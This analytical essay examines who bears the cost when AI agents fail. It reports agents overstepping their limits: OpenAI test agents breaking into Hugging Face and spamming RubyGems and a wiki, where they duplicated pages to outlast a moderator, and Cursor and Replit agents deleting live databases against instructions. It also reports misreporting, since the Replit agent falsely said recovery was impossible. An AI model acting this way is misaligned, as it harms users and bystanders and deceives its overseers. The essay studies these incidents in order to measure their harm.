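The cost table also has a row for what the risk-taker gained by skipping a safeguard. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents misusing an internal system, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. The system failed a week later. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to Hugging Face began. By continuing the test, OpenAI gained perhaps a few weeks of uninterrupted research. It concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond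 earlier, but nobody outside the company can say what it would have lost by pausing longer.

### The request for $100m

The only large sum made public is a poor guide to any of these losses. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, demanded that OpenAI publish the agents' full traces and commit $100m worth of computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build defences against cyberattacks. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July.

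Delangue's figure is the size of a future project, not an estimate of the damage, although Constantin describes the request as an invoice. The people who would use the computing power are not necessarily those who lost time or data, and the price to a customer may be well above what it costs OpenAI to supply. If OpenAI had agreed, handing over the computing power would have counted as a transfer, and using it would have counted as defence spending. Neither amount would measure what Hugging Face lost in July, which might be far below $100m.

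The request for traces could matter more for measurement, because a full trace would show which users' files the agents opened and therefore who else has a loss to report.

### RubyGems and a dormant wiki

California's attorney general alleges, in a lawsuit not yet decided, that OpenAI's agents harmed other websites in spring 2026. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) summarises the allegations. Agents allegedly uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, in May and June. RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May and removed more than 500 packages. Agents also allegedly made about 17,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language programming site.

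In May, RubyGems' maintainers announced the suspension and blamed bot accounts that had uploaded more than 500 junk packages, SecurityWeek reported at the time. They said existing packages were intact. In September, RubyGems said it could not establish from its own evidence who was responsible and had found no evidence that attempts to steal users' keys had succeeded, according to Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack*.

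The case against OpenAI comes mainly from Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They found hundreds of packages with "oai" in their names, which is weak evidence alone because anyone can put those letters in a package name. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, gives more weight to the finding that the packages fetched files similar to those that agents had fetched through the wiki, using similar tricks. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. OpenAI therefore looks likely to be responsible for the RubyGems flood, though RubyGems has not been able to confirm it.

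The losses at RubyGems were mostly time. A member of its security team wrote during the flood that the team had been working on it for hours. People who wanted to open an account had to wait up to four days, while existing users were unaffected. Kitts and colleagues record that the flood had stopped by 13 May, but the maintainers kept registrations closed while they tightened the limits on new accounts. The later days of the delay are closer to a defensive measure than a direct loss, because the new limits will also keep out other spammers.

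The need to replace RubyGems access keys should not be counted as a harm caused by the agents. RubyGems cancelled its older keys in July after fixing a security flaw that the agents had allegedly tried to exploit in May. According to Kitts and colleagues, the fix came from an independent discovery of the flaw, so users would have had to replace their keys even without the agents.

Estimates of the number of packages vary widely. Kitts and colleagues counted more than 2,000 submissions over two days, while Mend's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* puts the total at tens of thousands, from thousands of accounts. Mend took part in the response, so it may have seen uploads that outsiders could not, but it also sells the security product that it credits with spotting the flood. The disagreement matters little for the loss, which came from the staff hours and the closed registrations. Both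 would probably have been similar with half as many packages.

The wiki case is much smaller, and it is clearer who was at fault. The wiki had received only about 20 edits in a decade before the agents made nearly 17,000, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. The site was open to public edits (Fortune, 2026), so the agents could do harm without breaking in. According to Willison's timeline, a human moderator noticed the spam and cleaned it up on 2 June. Two weeks later the agents returned with some 13,000 edits in a week, and made extra copies of pages that the moderator was likely to delete.

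None of these accounts includes a statement from the wiki's operator, so the moderator's deletions are the main evidence of a loss. If undoing each of the 17,000 edits took ten seconds, the work would take 47 hours, worth about $1,400 at $30 an hour. A tool for deleting pages in bulk could reduce that to an hour or two. Either way, the loss is far smaller than any at Hugging Face, but without such a tool one volunteer might have spent more than a working week on the cleanup.

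### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent doing a routine task deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. PocketOS was the user. The operator was Cursor, which makes the agent, and the developer was Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.6 model the agent ran on. The rental businesses and their renters were bystanders.

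*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of the damage. PocketOS restored its data from the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined recently were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them, and Crane expected that problem to take weeks to fix.

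The loss reached three groups within a day. PocketOS lost staff time, the rental businesses lost working time, and some renters probably lost part of their morning. Crane doesn't say how long the renters waited, or whether any business turned one away or gave a reserved car to somebody else. He also doesn't say how many businesses were involved, so even a rough total is impossible.

Crane wrote all this before he knew that the data would be recovered. Railway, which hosted the database, recovered it on the Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed to ABC News that staff did so within 30 minutes of the chief executive contacting Crane (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has all its data again, and Tom's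 Hardware reported that the data was recovered "apparently in full".

The three months of bookings were missing for about two days before PocketOS recovered them. The remaining harm was a weekend of disruption and the work of repairing it, some of which may have been wasted because people had already rebuilt many of the records by hand. The billing problem was probably also much smaller than Crane feared. His post had more than 6.8 million views within days, but anyone who uses it to measure the loss will overstate the lasting damage. The OECD's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records "significant data loss".

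Railway does not fit neatly into any of the four roles. It had a contract with PocketOS, and it let customers' software delete data through the same channel that the agent used. It also bore some of the cost, since its staff did the recovery work and it changed its rules so that deletions through that channel take effect only after 48 hours. The recovery depended on off-site backups Railway keeps for hardware failures and natural disasters. As with the backups discussed earlier, only a small part of their cost belongs in an account of agent failures. A complete cost table would need a column for suppliers such as Railway.

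The people involved disagree about who skipped a safeguard. Crane blames Cursor because its agent ignored instructions against destructive commands, and Railway because its system required no confirmation and kept backups in the same place as the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" holding a key with full permissions. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's design had made it too easy to create such a key. PocketOS had no recent copy of its data with another company. All three firms may therefore have saved something by skipping safeguards, and the row for skipped safeguards should have an entry for each. None of them has published the figures needed to fill it.

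Neither Crane nor Railway mentions any compensation. Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he wrote his post. It is unclear whether PocketOS gave the rental businesses a credit. Unless somebody paid privately, the losses stayed with those who first bore them.

Public attention may have made the final loss smaller. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted a database and asked for help in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. An agent may not have been involved, but the deletion went through the same kind of command. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps disaster backups whether or not customers set up their own. If Railway had a copy of this customer's data too, whether the loss was temporary or permanent may have depended on whether the chief executive heard about it.

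### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies, although Lemkin had told it to make no further changes. He described the incident on X as it unfolded.

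The agent told Lemkin that a restore was impossible, but he tried Replit's restore function anyway and got the data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding the records, and a survey that reached him that afternoon would have recorded a permanent loss. His actual loss was some time and a good deal of confidence in the product.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised publicly and promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble", without naming an amount. A few days earlier, Lemkin had posted that he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan. If the refund covered only fees, it was probably in the hundreds of dollars or the low thousands. Ten hours of a founder's time, at a hypothetical $100 an hour, would be worth more than the charges Lemkin reported. The refund transfers part of the loss to Replit.

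Replit probably spent much more on prevention than on the refund. Masad announced that Replit had begun automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones. The software firm in the dental example declined to buy the same precaution, but Replit had a strong reason to build it after an embarrassing public failure.

The deletion did no obvious harm to bystanders. The executives in the database had presumably never agreed to let an agent handle their details, but their records were lost only for a short time. Lemkin had been working on the app for little more than a week, and no rental desk or dental practice depended on it. The same deletion a year later, in an app with thousands of customers, could have had effects much closer to those of the PocketOS incident.

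### The empty cells

The public record for the three main incidents looks like this when sorted by party:

| Party | Hugging Face | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | OpenAI: repairs, advisers, a shelved model; no sum | PocketOS: a weekend of repairs, legal advice; no sum | Lemkin: lost time; no sum |
| Operator | OpenAI (same losses) | Cursor: nothing reported | Replit: refund and new safeguards; no sum |
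| Developer | OpenAI (same losses) | Anthropic: nothing reported | Nothing reported |
| Bystanders hit first | Hugging Face: repairs, forensic work; no sum | Rental businesses: manual work; number of firms unknown | Nothing reported |
| Bystanders further away | Hugging Face's users: changed tokens, copied files; number unknown | Renters: possible delays; number unknown | Nothing reported |
| Compensation | None agreed by 27 July 2026 | None reported | Refund promised; amount unknown |

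A company with "nothing reported" may still have borne a loss. Cursor and Anthropic may have spent weeks investigating the deletion at PocketOS, and customers may have left Cursor for a competitor. Companies have little reason to publish such losses unless investors or a court ask for them.

These reports omit indirect losses, because none covers firms that avoided or gave up agents after reading about the failures. Crane, one of the victims, however, told ABC News a few days after the deletion that he would still use AI every day. The reports also omit distress, although Crane's post leaves little doubt that he felt some.

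Several of the other cells would be easy to fill. Hugging Face has its forensic invoices and its record of changed tokens, PocketOS knows how many businesses it serves, and Replit knows what it refunded. Only the rental businesses could reconstruct the renters' delays, and even they probably could not after a few months.

### Who writes case reports

A case report can trace a loss much further than a company's accounts can. Cursor's accounts, for example, would not show a loss at a car-rental desk on a Saturday morning. But a handful of such reports is too few to show how often agents fail. According to the California complaint, OpenAI privately told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of those episodes may have harmed nobody, but they far outnumber the incidents that anybody has described in detail.

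The number of known cases also depends on how hard people look. In September Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers called the Nightingale collective had searched for traces of the agents and found further websites where agents apparently built by OpenAI had acted without permission. For the official inquiry, Fortune (2026) reported in August, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This excluded the activity on RubyGems and the wiki.

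Small losses rarely get a case report. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the customer johanstivenrengifo described asking Railway's own agent to look into a connection error. The agent deleted a disk with about 400 MB of backups of a live database. The thread has no replies. Counting such complaints would also introduce errors, because some of the reported losses never happened. Another customer, danniel-porto, reported a similar deletion in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, but Railway replied automatically that the system had discarded the change before applying it.

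The famous cases also don't show how large a typical loss is. Crane and Lemkin could both reach a large audience, and their stories were alarming enough to spread, so an average of their losses would describe failures that make the news. The typical failure may be a mistake with a file that somebody restores in five minutes, or a permanent loss at a little-known firm.

Nearly everyone who writes a detailed report has something at stake. Crane was in dispute with his suppliers. Railway's reply to him also advertised its safer ways of connecting agents, and OpenAI was under pressure from regulators and politicians when it published its report. Comparing accounts from parties with opposing interests helps. Breached.Company compared four accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion, by OpenAI, Hugging Face, the outside investigators and the supplier of the software involved. The accounts agreed on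 the forensic evidence of how the intrusion happened and corrected the early story of a single agent at work over one weekend. OpenAI and Hugging Face have both explained at length how it happened, but neither has published what it cost.

People with the smallest losses have the least reason to write about them. A renter who waited an hour for a car that Saturday would have blamed the rental desk, and probably still doesn't know that an AI agent was involved.

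## Incident databases: counting who is harmed

Nobody seems to have published a count of agent failures that separates users, operators, developers and bystanders. Incident databases seem like a natural place to count how often these failures harm outsiders because, unlike case reports, they hold thousands of events in a common format. Some researchers have separated users from outsiders for AI of all kinds, and others have isolated agents without sorting the victims.

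### How events get into the databases

Anyone can submit a press report to the AI Incident Database through a web form, and editors review the reports and group those about the same event into one incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,505 as of June 2026. The database defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event", so it includes near misses and unproven claims. A few people, mostly current or former editors, have each submitted hundreds of reports, and the collection partly reflects their interests. AIAAIC, a similar hand-curated catalogue, held 2,249 entries in June 2026.

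The OECD's monitor relies on software, as described in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. An AI system then picks out the AI incidents and sorts them by severity, type of harm and type of stakeholder affected. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) compared the monitor with the work of human editors in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* and found that it catches more events but contains many more duplicates.

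MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to reclassify entries from the older AI Incident Database. It shows the entities allegedly involved and severity scores for ten categories of harm, but adds no new incidents.

### One deletion, field by field

The PocketOS deletion shows what the main fields can record. The AI Incident Database's guide for editors defines the developer as whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the system. The deployer is whoever is responsible for it in real use. An editor following these definitions might fill in the fields like this:

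| Field | Likely entry for PocketOS | Role in the cost table |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, Cursor | Developer and operator |
| Deployer | Cursor, PocketOS or both | Operator, user or both |
| Harmed or nearly harmed parties | PocketOS, rental businesses, renters | User and bystanders |

There is no field for the user, so an editor could list PocketOS as a deployer, a harmed party or both. The list of harmed parties gives names but no amounts, and it doesn't mark the renters as people who had never dealt with Cursor. The list is still useful because editors nearly always fill it in, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Anyone who knows who set the task can usually work out which names belong to bystanders.

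The AI Incident Database has an optional set of fields from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to the database's instructions to coders, one field records whether a specific harmed entity is "potentially identifiable", even if nobody has identified it yet. Coders would answer yes for the renters and no for a loss of public trust in agents, so the field roughly separates direct losses from indirect ones.

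Researchers who recode the entries add their own rules, which can leave a victim out of the count. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) records at most two types of affected party per incident, keeping the most severe harms when there are more than two. Its scheme has separate labels for an organisation using the AI, organisations beyond the user and individuals beyond the user. The PocketOS deletion harmed all three, so one would have to be left out, probably the renters.

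### What the published counts show

Richards and colleagues sorted the victims in all 962 incidents. The public suffered harm in 39% of them, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. Many incidents harmed more than one of these groups. The figures cover every kind of AI, including Tesla's driver-assistance system and police software that locates gunfire. "The public" also includes people cheated by criminals who used faked voices or videos.

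Li and colleagues looked only at generative AI. Most of their 499 incidents harmed people or organisations that had not interacted with the system. But 198 involved malicious use, such as fraud and fake pornography, and about 80 more involved undisclosed or unwelcome use, such as sending AI-written stories to magazines. Neither group fits the definition of an agent failure, since the users got what they wanted. Harm to people who did interact with the systems came mostly from faults in development, especially false statements by chatbots. Without the deliberate misuse, the share of incidents that harmed outsiders would be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

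Other counts find the opposite. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, the vast majority of which harmed the person using the system. *AI Harmonics* (2025) also reports that users and vulnerable groups bear the most harms. Li and colleagues think the difference comes from generative AI itself. That may explain part of it, but how each count treats crime probably matters as much. MIT's tracker labels about half of all reported incidents as intentional, so the people harmed in a count that includes intentional incidents are largely crime victims.

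The best source on agents is *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and separated real harm from demonstrations. The Replit deletion counts as real harm, while a flaw that let a crafted email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The researchers' employer sells security products for agents, so it has an interest in how serious the problem looks, but they avoid turning their counts into failure rates.

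Ninety-two of the records involve no attacker. Most of these concern physical machines rather than software agents, or systems whose output a person acted on. The breakdown by autonomy shows 38 in which a generative AI agent acted by itself, and 34 of those involved real harm. That is probably the closest published figure to a count of agent failures as defined here. Another 44 harmful records involve an attack, and these include the borderline cases in which outsiders tricked an agent. Kumar and colleagues did not sort any of these records by who suffered the harm, and found too little information on financial losses to analyse.

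Wang and colleagues use a larger sample of 695 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, but they define an agent more loosely, so the sample includes a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. In 453 of the incidents a person took part at each step, and in the other 242 the system took the lead. They count incidents by type of failure and level of autonomy, not by victim, although they noted the affected parties while coding.

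Counting failures by who was harmed would therefore take fairly little work. Two people could read the sources behind the 34 registry records, assign each victim a role, and report the share of failures that harmed at least one bystander. If that share were half, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 66%. The larger set from Wang and colleagues would give a narrower interval, but someone would first have to remove the entries about chatbots and crimes. Neither set would show how financial losses are divided among the parties, because few entries include an amount.

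### Which failures reach the press

Almost every entry in the general databases starts with a press report, and journalists ignore most small losses. Companies rarely report incidents themselves. Of 1,901 AI incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to companies with US securities filings, the companies reported 33.

This bias probably makes failures that harm bystanders look more common than they are. A firm can keep quiet about a deletion that hurt only itself, and if the operator compensates it, the two may agree not to discuss it. When an agent knocks a public service offline, the failure is much harder to hide and more newsworthy. Private settlements mostly keep harms to users out of the record, because users have a contract to settle under.

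Within each recorded event, however, bystanders' losses are easier to miss than users'. A user knows that an agent was involved and often has a trace to prove it, but bystanders such as the PocketOS renters may not know. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built on news reports cover dramatic events better than diffuse ones, and the harm is diffuse when several hundred strangers each lose an hour. So a database could exaggerate the share of failures that reach bystanders while understating their losses.

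### One entry, many victims

A count of incidents doesn't show how many people were harmed or whether they used the agent. In one incident that Wang and colleagues describe, OpenAI's Operator agent bought a dozen eggs for about $31 when a journalist had asked it only to find cheap ones. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent took a cloud service offline in mainland China for roughly 13 hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent. Each counts as one incident, and Kumar and colleagues warn that their registry also keeps one record per event, however many people it harmed.

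This rule hides bystanders, who tend to be harmed in larger numbers than users. Suppose ten incidents each harm one user, and three of them also harm 1,000 bystanders each. Bystanders then appear in 30% of the incidents but make up more than 99% of the people harmed. Counting people, however, can overstate bystanders' share of the losses. If each user loses $5,000 and each bystander loses $5, bystanders bear $15,000 of the $65,000 total, or 23%.

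Adding victim counts to old entries is also hard. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many harms the AI Incident Database's entries on chatbots and self-harm represented. Their estimate for twelve entries from 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of that range came from two entries that summarised broad problems rather than single events.

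### The missing denominator

None of the databases records how many tasks agents complete without trouble, so a rise in recorded incidents could mean that agents fail more often, that people use them more, or that journalists have become more interested.

In the same study of chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues show how much this can matter. They estimate that the number of US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations about self-harm rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share in which the chatbot responded this way fell by almost half. They had to extrapolate from figures OpenAI published about its own users, and no operator seems to have published equivalent figures for agents.

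Without a denominator, even the direction of a trend is doubtful. *The CASE Framework* (2026) lists 62 agent failures: 5 in 2023, 9 in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 11 from January to July 2026. It calls the record "accelerating", but 11 in seven months is a yearly rate of about 19, roughly half the 2025 figure. Because agent use was growing quickly, the drop more likely reflects a delay in reporting than a real fall in failures.

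Without a count of tasks as the denominator, incident data can make the wrong kind of agent look dangerous to bystanders, though it doesn't consistently understate or overstate harm to them. Suppose booking agents harm a bystander once in 10,000 tasks and coding agents once in 100,000. If coding agents do 50 times as many tasks, they will produce five times as many entries with harmed bystanders, even though they harm bystanders a tenth as often per task. A bystander's risk also depends on how many agents other people run around them, which a count of tasks per user would not show.

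### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them, release them and later catch some more. The share of marked fish in the second catch shows roughly what share of all the fish they caught the first time. The same method, called capture–recapture, can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

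Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of incidents in the two databases, m is the number they share, and N is the estimated total. If one database has 120 incidents, the other has 80 and they share 40, then N is 120 × 80 / 40 = 240. The second database contains a third of the first one's incidents, so it presumably contains a third of all incidents, and 80 is a third of 240. Together the databases list 160 different incidents, which leaves 80 that are in neither.

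The method assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. That assumption fails when both databases draw on the same newspapers. Suppose there were 1,000 failures and the press covered 240 of them. If each database were an independent random sample of the press coverage, the two would share about 40 incidents and the formula would give 240, which is the number of failures the press covered and misses the other 760. If both databases were also more likely to include the most famous cases, they would share more than 40 and the estimate would be even lower.

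Wang and colleagues found 20 incidents in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database with "agent" in the title. Six appeared in both, so 30 different incidents were found, and the formula estimates a total of about 53. The estimate is fragile because the overlap is so small. Four shared incidents would have given 80, and eight would have given 40. Shared newspapers push the estimate down. Selecting incidents by title pushes it up, because editors at one database may have written "agent" where editors at the other wrote "bot".

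Comparing two databases to estimate how many incidents are missing doesn't work when one already includes the other's records. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a paper on a merged collection of aviation accident records, describes a plan to estimate missing accidents by comparing the collection with two global lists. The researchers dropped the plan because the collection already included both lists. Comparing the MIT tracker with the AI Incident Database would fail for the same reason. The two share all their incidents, so the formula would give an estimate of zero missing incidents.

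Even a good estimate of the number of unrecorded incidents would be little help in estimating unrecorded losses. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of the method to deaths at sea. It estimates that the records captured 53% to 72% of fatal incidents but 62% to 81% of deaths, presumably because large disasters are harder to overlook. Unrecorded agent failures are probably also smaller, on average, than recorded ones. The exceptions would be failures that harm many bystanders without anyone noticing that an agent was responsible, and comparing press-based databases cannot reveal those.

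A better second list would come from a source that doesn't depend on the press, such as the support tickets of a company that hosts databases. Railway's forum, for instance, contains complaints about deletions that never made the news. Such a list would still be mostly users, because bystanders can't file support tickets.

### What companies must report

Companies know about many more failures than journalists do, so mandatory reporting could fill much of the gap, but current laws are too narrow to do this. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the law applies to only a handful of developers and does not require them to publish the reports.

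As signed, California's SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face caused neither, and Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover it. A report under SB 53 must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. It need not list the people harmed or estimate their losses.

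California may require more. In November 2026 the state released its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). New York and Illinois have also passed laws requiring incident reporting for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect in 2027.

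Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers more companies but only certain uses of AI. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, must report serious incidents to national authorities. These include death and serious harm to health or property, whether the victim is a user, a bystander or anyone else. But providers do not have to report the size of the loss or how it was divided, and the authorities do not have to publish the reports. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 73 may produce few reports for some time.

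If a coding agent deleted a car-rental database, the incident would normally fall outside both laws, because SB 53 requires an injury or a catastrophe and Article 73 requires a high-risk use. Regulators could learn a lot about bystanders by lowering those thresholds and asking on the form how many people outside the company and its customers lost something, and roughly how much.

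## Surveys of companies and consumers

Surveys can capture losses that never made the news. They also include people whose agents caused no trouble, so they can be used to estimate how common losses are, which incident databases can't do alone. Several firms published surveys of AI losses in 2025 and 2026, some reporting average losses of several million dollars per company. These averages are much less reliable than the percentages in the same surveys, mostly for reasons that two critics of cybercrime surveys gave in 2011.

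### How one answer can add $1bn

Researchers estimate a country's total loss from a survey by multiplying the average loss per respondent, counting people who lost nothing as zero, by the population. Florêncio and Herley argued in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011) that cybercrime estimates produced this way deserve "no faith whatever", even though the method starts from what people report losing and so looks sounder than Detica's multiplication of guesses.

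*Cybercrime as a Tragedy of the Commons* (Schneier, 2012) quotes an essay that shows how one false answer can distort a survey's estimate of total losses. If 5,000 people answer on behalf of 200 million, each respondent stands for 40,000 people, so each dollar reported adds $40,000 to the total. One person who falsely claims to have lost $25,000 therefore adds $1bn. Somebody who lost nothing can claim any amount, but nobody can report a negative loss, so no opposite false claim can cancel this one.

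Readers of Schneier's blog objected that a victim who lost $25,000 and didn't report it would cancel out a false report of the same amount. Embarrassed victims may well stay silent, so the objection is fair, and Florêncio and Herley go too far when they write that the bias is always upward. But a victim can't understate a loss by more than its full amount, while overstatements have no limit, so the largest errors are likely to be overstatements.

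The US Federal Trade Commission's 2006 survey of identity theft reached 4,917 people, and the researchers discarded two of the answers as unreliable. Keeping them would have added $37.3bn to the estimate of losses and tripled it. Even without such outliers, the commission's estimates varied widely, from $47bn in 2004 to $15.6bn in 2006 and $54bn in 2008.

### Why so few answers matter

Honest answers can also give an unstable average if losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large cases make up most of the total. Florêncio and Herley compare cybercrime losses to household wealth. The richest 1% of American households own about a third of the wealth, so a random survey of 1,000 households measures that third from about ten answers. They describe such quantities with a Pareto distribution, in which the top fraction *P* of people holds a share *W* of the total:

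W = P^((α − 2)/(α − 1))

The closer α is to 2, the more concentrated the quantity is. American wealth has an α of about 2.32, which implies that the richest 1% hold 33% of the wealth and the richest 5% hold 48%.

Cybercrime victims are also rare, so few respondents have a loss to report. If 2% of 1,000 respondents are victims, only 20 people report losses, and each is 5% of that group. If losses were as concentrated as wealth, one victim would account for about half of the national estimate.

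Florêncio and Herley concluded that one or two answers account for most of the total in many published estimates. Few surveys publish individual answers, so they mostly inferred this from the gap between the mean loss and the median (the loss of the victim in the middle). In a phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the mean was $857 and the median $200. In a Pareto distribution with a gap of that size, the top 1% of victims bear 59% of the losses. An earlier Gartner survey had only about 128 victims, so its top 1% was one person. This is good evidence that a few answers can greatly change an estimate, but the exact shares depend on the losses following a Pareto distribution, which nobody had checked for these surveys.

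They would disregard any survey whose methods are not disclosed, and any estimate published without the median or some other measure of concentration. If the mean is more than about four times the median, which is the ratio for American wealth, an ordinary random sample may have to be impractically large. They also want researchers to check the largest answers for errors and fabrication.

### What EY's respondents counted as a loss

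The best-known figure for AI losses comes from a survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) of 975 senior executives in 21 countries, all with some responsibility for AI at organisations with more than $1bn in annual revenue. Of these executives, 99% reported that their organisations had lost money from "AI-related risks", and 64% reported losses of more than $1m. EY "conservatively estimated" the mean loss at $4.4m. Among the 100 British respondents, 55% reported losses of more than $1m, and the mean was $3.9m (EY, 2025). EY's later *AI risk is already hitting the P&L. What do CFOs do next?* cites the survey series and gives a mean of $4.9m.

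EY gives no median, so Florêncio and Herley would discard the estimate. But 64% of the companies lost more than $1m, so the median must be above $1m and the mean is less than 4.4 times the median. Losses could still be worryingly concentrated, but not extremely so. EY's *How can responsible AI bridge the gap between investment and impact?* also compares firms that lost "more than US$10 million" with those that lost "US$1 million or less". This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that respondents chose a range instead of entering a number, which would limit how much one wild answer could distort the estimate. EY multiplied the mean by the size of its own sample to get $4.3bn, and didn't extrapolate to other companies.

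The broad definition of a loss is a much bigger problem. The most common risks that had hurt these companies were breaches of AI regulations (57%), setbacks to sustainability goals (55%) and biased outputs (53%). In Britain, 52% named high energy use. The article for finance chiefs also lists time and money spent on pilots that never became working products. A company could report a failed pilot even if no agent had done anything wrong. With a question this broad, it is unsurprising that 99% of the companies had lost something. Quoting $4.4m as the average cost of agent failures probably overstates it many times over.

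Many of the executives also had limited information on which to base their answers. Two thirds of the companies let employees build or deploy their own AI agents, and half of those said they lacked a clear view of what employees were doing with the agents. EY has a commercial interest too, since it sells advice and software for managing AI risks.

EY's newest survey, *Trust in Agentic AI* (EY, 2026), asks about agents directly, and EY published the first round on 3 December. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), EY and Oxford Economics asked 1,754 business and government leaders, and 99% reported at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that somebody had to deal with. EY did not ask how serious the problems were, so the survey has no mean or median loss. The 99% figure also includes near misses, which are not agent failures,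 and a clerk correcting a wrong date before an email goes out may be enough for a yes.

EY also asked organisations that had seen an agent take an incorrect action whether they had stopped every such action before it took effect. Among those without EY's recommended set of controls, 62% said they had, and the other 38% had not or could not say. Among those with the controls, 77% said they had. The 38% is probably closer than the 99% to the share of organisations with a real agent failure, although an action can take effect without causing anyone a loss.

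WitnessAI, which sells security software for AI, asked 300 decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees about the cost of "AI-related security incidents". *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 43% put the cost at $2m or more over the past year, so the median was below $2m. Security incidents include attacks by criminals as well as agents' own mistakes. Only 18% of respondents said their security team had listed and approved every agent in use, so the others are unlikely to have been able to add up the costs from all their agents.

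### Stray agents that look like malicious bots

PYMNTS, a payments news and research company, found that 57.1% of companies with at least $1bn in revenue had "incidents or losses involving malicious bots and AI agents". The figure appears in its article *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), about the lawsuit over OpenAI's test agents, so readers could easily mistake it for the share of large companies that agent failures have harmed.

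The wording covers far more than that. "Incidents or losses" includes an attack that a company blocked at no extra cost. A malicious bot does what its owner wants, so the damage it causes is cybercrime rather than an agent failure. Most bots are also much simpler than AI agents, and companies were fighting them long before language models existed.

But the 57.1% probably includes some agent failures too. A company can see what hits its systems but usually can't see what the sender intended. RubyGems blamed the flood of junk packages on bot accounts months before other researchers traced it to OpenAI's agents, and Hugging Face first reported its break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. Both could honestly have answered yes to a question about malicious agents. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports on a survey by Darwinium, a fraud-prevention company,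 in which about 40% of firms, and 52% of banks, could not tell good agent traffic from bad. To separate failures from attacks, a survey would have to ask whether the company ever learned who ran the agent and whether that party had intended the harm, and many companies would have to answer that they don't know.

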